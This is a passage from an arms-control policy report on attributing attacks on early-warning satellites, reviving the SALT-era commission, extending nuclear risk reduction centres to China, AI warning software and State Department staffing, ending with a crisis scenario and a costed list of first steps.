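| Jamming | Sometimes a rough location | Who ordered it, and whether it was deliberate |
| Cyber attack | That a service failed | Almost everything, until investigators finish |

Tracking works best for approaches and destructive tests. In January 2022 a commercial telescope network detected the Chinese satellite Shijian-21 towing a dead navigation satellite out of geostationary orbit. China had said that Shijian-21 would test ways of dealing with debris, which it did, but the same manoeuvre could remove a working warning satellite. Ground telescopes also can't see satellites in daylight or through cloud, so an approach may go unobserved for hours.

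Engineers often locate a jammer transmitting towards a satellite by using a neighbouring satellite that picks up a weaker copy of the signal. The two copies arrive at slightly different times, and the difference places the jammer somewhere along a curve on the Earth's surface. The satellites' motion also makes the copies differ in frequency, which gives a second curve, and the jammer is near the point where the curves cross.

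Suppose the satellites are three degrees apart in geostationary orbit, or about 2,200 kilometres, and 36,000 kilometres from the jammer. A timing error of one microsecond corresponds to 300 metres of signal path, so the error on the ground is roughly

$$300\ \text{m} \times \frac{36{,}000}{2{,}200} \approx 5\ \text{km}$$

Errors in the satellites' known positions add to this. Locating a jammer to within five kilometres is enough to identify the country it is in in most places, but perhaps not near a border or a front line. Jammers fit on trucks and ships, and one state can operate them from another's territory. Some interference is accidental, for example when an operator points an antenna at the wrong satellite. If a jammer targets receivers on the ground rather than the satellite, the satellite may detect nothing.

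A cyber attack leaves its evidence inside the victim's computers, where the attacker may have planted false clues. Malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code meant to implicate North Korea, but Britain and the United States later blamed Russian military intelligence. Western governments took ten weeks to attribute the February 2022 attack on the Viasat network. That was quick for such an investigation, but a president facing a missile warning has about ten minutes. Satellites can also fail without being attacked. In 2010 the communications satellite Galaxy 15 stopped obeying commands and drifted for months, probably because of an electrostatic discharge.

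A government that does identify the attacker may keep quiet, because a state that publishes evidence of cheating may lose its ability to detect the next case. Coe and Vaynman refer to work by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on this dilemma. If a government showed how its analysts located a jammer, for example, the other side's engineers would learn how to hide a better one.

AI may improve satellite tracking by finding small manoeuvres in large amounts of data. But Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that better monitoring does not always make agreements easier, because states can also use the information for spying. Software that predicts where a Russian satellite will be tomorrow would help to enforce a keep-out zone, but also to aim a weapon at it.

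### Are promises nobody can check worth having?

Many specialists think little of the existing promises. Su and colleagues quote experts who say that commitments to human control provide "little more than an illusion of safety" unless benchmarks and governance frameworks support them. The New Paradigms Forum calls the Lima statement "low-hanging fruit". The worst precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections. The United States had given up its biological weapons programme, but the Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran the largest such programme in history.

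Other unverified promises did change which weapons armed forces had. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. The United States removed them from its surface ships and brought thousands home from abroad. Russia also made large cuts, although American officials later concluded that it had not done everything it promised. Both governments had their own reasons to want tighter control of these weapons as the Soviet Union broke up.

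Leaders' motives for cheating matter more than the absence of inspectors. The Soviet leadership thought secret biological weapons were worth having, but few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war, so an unchecked promise against it is likely to hold. Promises are most likely to fail when keeping them would make an armed force spend more or act more slowly, such as a promise to keep separate software for radar and satellite data. Outsiders couldn't easily see a breach, and a programme manager under pressure to save money could commit one without intending to deceive anyone.

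Even so, people inside the government can use a promise. An official can write it into a contract that requires the supplier to give crews a way to reject the software's rating, and an instructor can have crews practise doing so. A vague promise is of little use for either purpose. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* criticises the nuclear-weapon states for not holding sustained discussions on how each would put human control into practice.

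A promise also changes what a rival expects, but not by much on its own. Suppose American analysts think there is an even chance that China keeps people in charge of its warning system. If 90% of governments that keep people in charge would say so publicly, but 60% of those that don't would also say so, the statement raises the analysts' estimate only to 60%. If 90% of governments that keep people in charge would also host a demonstration on a mock system, but only 20% of the others would, the demonstration would raise the estimate from 50% to 82%. A participant in ChinaTalk's podcast made a similarly modest claim for the Lima statement, saying that it showed both countries had the same intent but was not an agreement.

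A false promise not to jam warning satellites could be worse than no promise. If China and the United States had both promised never to jam a listed warning satellite and one of them did it anyway, the other could conclude that its rival was preparing for nuclear war, because nothing less would justify breaking the promise. A government that expects to jam these satellites in a conventional war should therefore reject the wartime ban and accept one that applies only in peacetime.

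## Changing the institutions

If a warning satellite stops transmitting during a crisis, its owner needs to ask other governments whether they were involved and get an answer from someone who would know. As far as the public record shows, nobody in Beijing or Washington is assigned to ask or answer such questions. Moscow and Washington built two institutions with similar roles, a commission that settled disputes over months and a pair of centres that pass messages within minutes. Both would need changes to deal with satellites and AI, and neither has included China.

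### How the SALT commission worked

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972, one on missile defences and one on offensive missiles. That December the United States and the Soviet Union created a Standing Consultative Commission to help carry them out. Its charter, the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972), also made it responsible for the 1971 agreement on accidental nuclear war, so a single body dealt with missiles, missile defences and interference with warning systems.

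Each side appointed a commissioner and a deputy to the Standing Consultative Commission. They met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could ask for an extra session. Under its regulations, they could exchange messages between sessions, bring in experts and set up working groups. Neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent, which made the exchanges franker, according to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976).

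The first session opened in May 1973, and by June 1974 the commissioners had finished two sets of procedures for replacing and dismantling launchers and missile defences. They spent about eleven months of the first three years in session. American agencies also had to agree on a position before each round. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* shows that this took several weeks of intense work before the 29th session. The commission kept meeting after the Cold War. Disarmament Diplomacy's *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement* (1997) reports that by August 1997 it had held 55 sessions, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined it.

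Later treaties had similar commissions. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, describe how well those commissions handled accusations of cheating.

In the early 1980s the United States found that the Soviet Union was building a warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The 1972 treaty allowed new warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. American officials raised the matter in the SALT commission in 1983. The Soviet side replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but eventually conceded in the commission that it would do that poorly. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it. By then American officials had reportedly warned that the Senate might not approve the next treaty, START, while the radar stood.

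Washington had also made its accusations public. Pringle wrote at the time, in *Reagan's accusations could destroy S.A.L.T. Treaty*, that this abandoned a decade of successful secret settlements. Publicity seems to have helped in the Krasnoyarsk case, because anyone could compare the radar's location with what the treaty allowed.

In 2007 Russia tested a missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, although it was essentially the existing single-warhead Topol-M. START required visible differences between types, and these two had none. The START commission agreed that Russia would mark the new missile's launchers and attach a red-painted box to its container. By a strict reading Russia was breaking the treaty, but the United States had decided not to make an issue of it. The digital fingerprint of a software version would similarly be an agreed way to identify something that outsiders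 can't otherwise tell apart.

The INF Treaty's commission failed to resolve a dispute over a Russian cruise missile. The United States first raised concerns about the missile in 2013, but the commission did not formally discuss it until late 2016, and Washington did not publicly identify it until late 2017. The two sides never agreed on the basic facts, and the treaty ended in August 2019. Podvig and Woolf conclude that the success of such commissions depends mainly on whether leaders want the agreement to survive. Procedure still mattered, because Moscow could more easily claim not to understand an accusation that came late and without details.

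### A commission for satellites and software

A new commission for China, Russia and the United States could copy most of the 1972 charter. New START let its commission change technical annexes without a new ratification, provided that the changes did not affect either side's substantive rights or obligations, and the new commission should have the same power. Under a satellite agreement, commissioners could replace a retired satellite on the confidential list. Under an AI agreement, they could add a test scenario after a new kind of rocket confused one country's warning software. They could not double the length of the list or allow jamming in wartime, because those changes would affect the parties' substantive rights or obligations.

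Some changes would be hard to classify. For example, a shorter deadline for answering messages seems technical but could force a government to staff an office at night. Senators may also see the power to make changes as a way to bypass them, so the text should require the administration to send Congress every change.

With three members, one may want to exploit a dispute between the other two. The charter should let any two members meet alone on a matter that concerns only them and then tell the third the result. It should also require an emergency session within days of suspected interference with a listed satellite. However, a charter cannot make a government attend. In November 2022, Russia called off a session of the New START commission a day before it was due to open in Cairo.

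Russia and the United States may be able to start without a new treaty. The 1971 agreement provides for consultations on implementing and amending it, and the 1972 charter gave that task to the SALT commission. The commission fell out of use after the United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002. If government lawyers decide that the charter is still in force, the two presidents could revive the commission by appointing commissioners.

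China is unlikely to join a commission at once, so a standing expert group would be a better first offer. The Russian diplomat Vladimir Zakharov told Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, that Beijing would accept working groups at most. He also expected Beijing to want concessions in return, such as cuts in American nuclear deterrent forces at bases in Japan, South Korea and the Philippines. This is one diplomat's guess, but it fits China's long refusal to join arms reduction talks.

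The group could be the first result of the dialogue on nuclear risks that the three presidents promised at Shenzhen. Each state would send a diplomat, a warning officer, a satellite operator and a software engineer, and keep the same people in the group for several years. They would work through invented incidents, so nobody would have to describe a real system. They would first write a standard message for reporting a failed satellite.

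Having the P5 host the group instead would reassure Britain and France. But five delegations would make frank talk harder, and the P5 are already quarrelling over nuclear testing. It makes more sense to begin with the United States, Russia and China, and brief Britain and France after each meeting.

Putting warning officers together has an encouraging precedent. At the end of 1999, when governments feared that the year-2000 computer bug might cause a false alarm, Russian and American officers watched American warning data together in Colorado for several weeks. In 2000 Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow. It never opened, partly because officials could not agree on who would pay taxes and who would be liable for accidents.

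Talks with China also face a legal obstacle. A defence act for fiscal 2000 bars the Pentagon from contacts that would create a security risk by exposing the Chinese military to American nuclear or space operations, among other subjects. Discussions of hypothetical incidents can probably avoid such exposure, but cautious Pentagon lawyers may disagree. Congress could remove the doubt with one sentence exempting talks on preventing accidental nuclear war.

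### Risk reduction centres and hotlines

A commission works too slowly to respond to an alarm. In September 1987 the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchange written notices in fixed formats over a dedicated link. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. Duty officers staff them day and night but do not negotiate. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* recounts that the notices have covered missile launches, under a 1988 agreement, and large strategic exercises, under a 1989 agreement.

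Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notices in twelve years, or nearly six a day. The routine was useful in itself, because it showed the officers handling the notices that the link worked and that someone was reading at the other end.

The centres have already taken on a new subject once. In 2013 Barack Obama and Putin agreed to use them for questions about dangerous cyber incidents. In October 2016 the Obama administration used this channel to warn Russia about interference in the American election. The message arrived, but a channel can do little more than deliver messages, and Russia went on denying everything. Adding satellites and AI would require a similar political agreement, new message formats and people who understand the answers.

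Leaders can also use hotlines to explain actions that a rival has seen and may misread. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate.

A notice also has to reach the people who watch for missiles. Norway told Russia and other countries in advance that it would launch a research rocket in January 1995, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and officers brought Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used for nuclear orders. Any new notice should therefore go to the warning centre and the foreign ministry at the same time.

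China has several lines to Washington but a poor record of using them. The two countries agreed on a leaders' hotline in 1998 and a defence telephone link in 2008, and later added a link for space. Kurt Campbell, Joe Biden's Asia adviser, said in 2021 that the few times Washington had tried a hotline, it had rung in empty rooms. China has complained too, saying that the Americans did not answer its emails after two Starlink satellites came close to the Chinese space station in 2021.

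Beijing could open a centre of its own, with direct links to Washington and Moscow. It could start by handling notices of missile and space launches. NTI's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) proposes that China and the United States discuss giving each other advance notice of ballistic missile tests, to match the agreements Russia already has with each of them. China has tested missiles over the Pacific three times, most recently in July 2026, according to Perry World House. The AI incident channel agreed in September could also run through the centre, which would avoid adding another hotline that might go unanswered.

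The Chinese armed forces might resist sharing information about incidents because foreign questions could expose their weaknesses. American officers will worry that telling China about a blind satellite would invite an attack. To reduce that risk, the standard message should give the time a satellite stopped transmitting, but not when its owner expects to repair it. The link should run over cables as well as satellites so that it still works if satellites fail.

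### What reorganisation has done to American offices

American presidents have reorganized the government's arms control staff for decades. From 1961 the United States had an independent Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to the Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, the Clinton administration folded the agency into the State Department in 1999, and the Bush administration merged the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus in 2005. The Obama administration separated arms control from nonproliferation again in 2010, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio recombined them in July 2025.

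The State Department currently divides responsibility for nuclear command issues between two bureaus. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026), the under secretary who runs both, explains that the merged Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation handles nuclear arms control, while a new Bureau of Emerging Threats handles space, cyberspace and AI. DiNanno described the second bureau's work mainly as countering adversaries, which is reasonable but differs from working out a rule that an adversary might accept.

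The under secretary could combine the two subjects, but also runs bureaus for counterterrorism, drugs and law enforcement, and military affairs. The combined budget is $9.1 billion a year, nearly all of it foreign assistance. The Arms Control Association warned in *Trump, Laureates Agree* (2025) that this larger portfolio would leave less time for work on weapons of mass destruction.

*One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans* (Schwartz and Wier, 2025) makes the best case for the merger. Schwartz and Wier, who both served in the State Department's nonproliferation bureau, point out that foreign diplomats had trouble understanding why the department had two overlapping bureaus, and that administrations of both parties had bypassed the under secretary by giving negotiations to special envoys. An under secretary with more to offer other countries might be harder to ignore. They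 also say that funding and staff matter much more than the merger.

That condition has not held up well. The department laid off about 1,350 people in July 2025, and nearly 3,000 left in all, including voluntary departures, according to Defense One's *State Department lays off 1,350 employees* (2025). The Arms Control Association says the cuts eliminated the entire Multilateral Nuclear Affairs team. A former official quoted in Nextgov's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* (2025) said they also largely eliminated the office of the envoy for emerging technology. The department lost many of its experts on new technology, including AI specialists and scientists with doctorates, in the same month that it created a bureau for the subject.

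The United States has also lost experience at senior levels. The Senior Foreign Service, the diplomatic equivalent of the generals, shrank from about 1,200 people in January 2025 to 725 in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says* (2026). The Pentagon's civilian staff fell by just over 10%. Defense One reports that the Joint Staff and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency were among the bodies that did not give Congress the required explanation for planned cuts. The agency used to supply the American inspectors for New START.

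The Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) argues that the US government has lost the trained people, routines and relationships it needs before a negotiation starts. A president can order talks quickly, but training someone who knows both how a warning satellite works and what Russia accepted in New START in 2010 takes years.

### One office and people who understand the systems

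The simplest change is to create a joint team reporting to the under secretary, with staff from both bureaus, the risk reduction centre, Strategic Command, the Space Force and the Pentagon's AI office. The team would write the combined American position and send a member to every related negotiation, including the Treasury-led AI dialogue with China. The secretary of state could create it quickly, though the Pentagon would have to lend staff. A White House coordinator would have more power over the Pentagon, but the next president might not keep the post. A new independent agency would last longest, but creating it would require an act of Congress and another reorganisation.

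The team should also have to approve the relevant parts of nuclear, space and AI policy while other offices are still drafting them. Otherwise the Space Force could buy a jammer to use against satellites that diplomats were offering to protect. Strategic Command would probably resist giving diplomats a say in nuclear policy. A time limit for objections, such as ten working days, would make the requirement easier to accept.

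Technical staff will be the hardest to recruit, because AI companies pay far more than the government and security clearances are slow. Borrowing staff from the national laboratories for two years at a time would help, as would training existing duty officers. Perry World House observes that AI's military consequences "run through organizations", so the team needs people who have worked in a warning centre as much as people who have built models.

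Congress can ask for a yearly report with figures that are hard to misrepresent, such as the number of unfilled posts, how often officers tested each foreign link and how long replies took, with a classified annex on real incidents. It could also require 60 days' notice before anyone closes the centre or the team. The executive branch will object to the work and the risk of leaks. In Britain, the Commons Defence Committee could ask for a similar report. The legislatures of China and Russia have no such control over nuclear forces, so those countries' leaders would have to demand the information themselves.

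Companies need a defined role because they hold some of the evidence. An AI supplier knows whether the same model has failed for another customer, and a satellite operator may notice a problem before the government does. Contracts should require suppliers to report relevant faults within a day, keep incident records and send no software updates during a crisis unless the commander asks. Satellite operators should report unexplained failures near listed satellites, and in return the government should protect their commercial secrets and pay for the extra work.

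Companies should advise negotiators but not take part in the negotiations. A supplier has a financial interest in which tests an agreement requires, and a satellite operator may want protection for its whole fleet. Companies also should not contact a foreign military about a missile warning. If a company's message contradicted the government's, the foreign military would not know which to believe.

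### A satellite goes silent

Suppose American and Chinese warships have collided near Taiwan, and both countries have raised their alert levels. At 5:00 a.m. Washington time, an American warning satellite stops transmitting. At 5:40, software at the warning centre reports two possible missile launches in northwestern China, using data from a second satellite with a poor viewing angle of the area.

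One of the apparent launches is a Chinese company's space rocket, and the other is sunlight reflected from high clouds. The silent satellite has an electrical fault, but at 5:40 nobody in either capital knows all three facts.

| Who | Present arrangements | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite operators | Can warn Chinese operators of a collision, but have no agreed way to ask about interference | Report the failure to the risk reduction centre within five minutes |
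| Risk reduction centre | Can message Moscow, but has no direct link to Beijing | Sends a standard message to both without asking permission |
| Warning crew | Reports to American commanders | The same, with foreign launch notices on the screen |
| President | Can call Xi or Putin once staff have arranged it | The same, with the centres already in contact |
| Commercial operators | Share what their contracts require | Must report unexplained failures nearby |
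| AI supplier | Does what its contract requires | Reports known faults and leaves the software alone |

Under present arrangements, the satellite's operators spend the first forty minutes trying to regain contact. If they suspect interference, the United States has to tell Russia under the 1971 agreement, but it does not have to tell China, the obvious suspect. A commander might want to ask China anyway, but would need permission to reveal that a warning satellite was blind.

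After the alarm, the crew has two or three minutes to judge it. China usually publishes airspace closures before a space launch, so an alert analyst might recognise the rocket, but no agreement ensures the crew sees that notice. Aides wake the president at about 5:45. Somebody suggests calling Xi Jinping, but finding him and an interpreter could easily take longer than a missile's flight. By about 5:55 the radars should have detected any incoming warheads. They detect none, and the alarm subsides.

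So this alarm would probably end without a war even today. The danger may be greater over the next few hours. The satellite is still silent, so American commanders send bombers to other airfields in case of an attack. China sees the movement and sends mobile missiles out of their garrisons, which seems to confirm the American suspicion.

The reforms would help most before the alarm. China would have given notice the previous day of the rocket's launch site, time and direction. At 5:05 the American centre would tell Beijing and Moscow that a listed satellite had stopped transmitting and that it did not know why, and ask about any activity nearby. By 5:15 a commercial operator would have reported that two of its own satellites had reset themselves in the same hour, which would suggest space weather was the cause. Beijing would have fifteen minutes to reply. It might deny any interference and,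 better still, postpone the launch until the satellite recovered.

If the launch went ahead, the crew could match one of the two reports to the Chinese notice at 5:40. The second would still need an explanation. The centre could ask China to confirm every launch in the past fifteen minutes without revealing what American sensors had recorded. The president might still be woken, but would hear that one report matched a space launch, the other was doubtful, and the satellite had probably failed by itself.

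A Chinese denial alone would be weak evidence, because an attacker would also deny attacking. The commercial data would be more convincing, since China does not control the company's satellites. An attacker might hide one missile behind an announced launch, but one missile could not disarm the United States. Later that day, the centres could explain bomber and missile movements while there was still time to reverse them. The expert group or the commission could then examine the incident and improve the message format.

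### One negotiation or several

Nuclear weapons, satellites and AI affect one another, so there is a case for covering them all in one negotiation. Russia could accept limits on attacks against warning satellites in return for limits on American interceptors, and China might trade launch notices for promises on AI. Such linkage can help. The Soviet Union gave up its Krasnoyarsk radar, which had doubtful military value, partly to save a treaty that it wanted much more.

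The Nuclear and Space Talks, which the United States and the Soviet Union opened in Geneva in 1985, show how linking subjects can delay agreement. The talks had separate groups for strategic missiles, intermediate-range missiles and space weapons, but the two sides agreed to consider all three subjects together. Moscow then made agreement on missiles depend on limits to Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. At Reykjavik in October 1986, the leaders came close to agreeing very deep cuts but failed because of their dispute over that programme. Gorbachev separated intermediate-range missiles from the package in February 1987, and the INF Treaty was ready by December. START followed in 1991, after Moscow had also loosened the link between strategic missiles and missile defence. The talks on space never produced a treaty.

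A simple calculation shows how much the trades have to achieve. Suppose there are three equally valuable agreements, each with an independent 50% chance of success in separate talks. On average, the governments would get one and a half of them. If they negotiate all three as a package that stands or falls together, the chance *p* for each part has to rise until

$$3p^3 = 1.5, \quad \text{so } p \approx 79\%$$

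Trading across subjects would have to raise each chance from 50% to 79% to break even. That might be possible between two governments that badly want a deal, but it seems unlikely for these three now.

Separate tracks with a few formal links are therefore the better choice. Each agreement would take effect when it was ready. The heads of the nuclear, space and AI delegations would meet before every round, exchange drafts and use the same definitions. Negotiators would make one agreement depend on another only where a government would otherwise refuse, as Russia may with warning satellites and interceptors. A single body could later oversee several agreements, as the SALT commission did. NTI also favours separate American dialogues with China and Russia, each covering cyber, space, AI and nuclear weapons.

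Under this approach, governments may sign the easy agreements and lose interest in the hard ones. A fixed review after two years, at which leaders would have to explain what was still missing, might help a little.

### What to do first

The table lists the changes on the American side in order. The costs are rough guesses, based on $250,000 a year for each employee. A desk staffed around the clock needs about five people, because a year has 8,760 hours and one person works about 1,700 of them.

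| Step | Who decides | Yearly cost | Likely resistance | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Create the joint team of 30 | Secretary of state, with the Pentagon | $7.5 million | Offices that lose control of drafts | Finding the people |
| 2. Staff three new desks at the risk reduction centre | Secretary of state; Congress for the money | $4 million | Satellite commanders who want secrecy | Step 1, for the message formats |
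| 3. Confirm the 1971 duty with Russia and rehearse it | The two governments | Very little | Critics of any contact during the Ukraine war | Step 2 |
| 4. Start the expert group | The three presidents | $1.5 million | Pentagon lawyers and the Chinese military | A date for the Shenzhen dialogue |
| 5. Agree on launch notices and link Beijing to the centres | Chinese and American leaders | Very little after installation | Chinese officers who value surprise | Step 2, and a staffed office in Beijing |
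| 6. Set up the commission | The three governments; legislatures if it comes with a treaty | $5 million | Senators wary of the annex power | At least one agreement for it to look after |

The reforms would cost about $18 million a year in total. The United States expects to spend an average of about $15 billion a year on operating and modernising its nuclear command and warning systems. The reforms would add roughly 0.1 percent to that, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

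The joint team and the extra desks need no foreign consent, so they should start now, even if the Miami summit in mid-December produces nothing. At the summit, Donald Trump could ask Xi to name the office that would answer a message at night, which would help with both the AI channel and launch notices. If China refuses, Russia and the United States can still rehearse their own procedure and leave a place for China in the message format. The commission should wait until there is an agreement for it to carry out, because it would have little to do before then.
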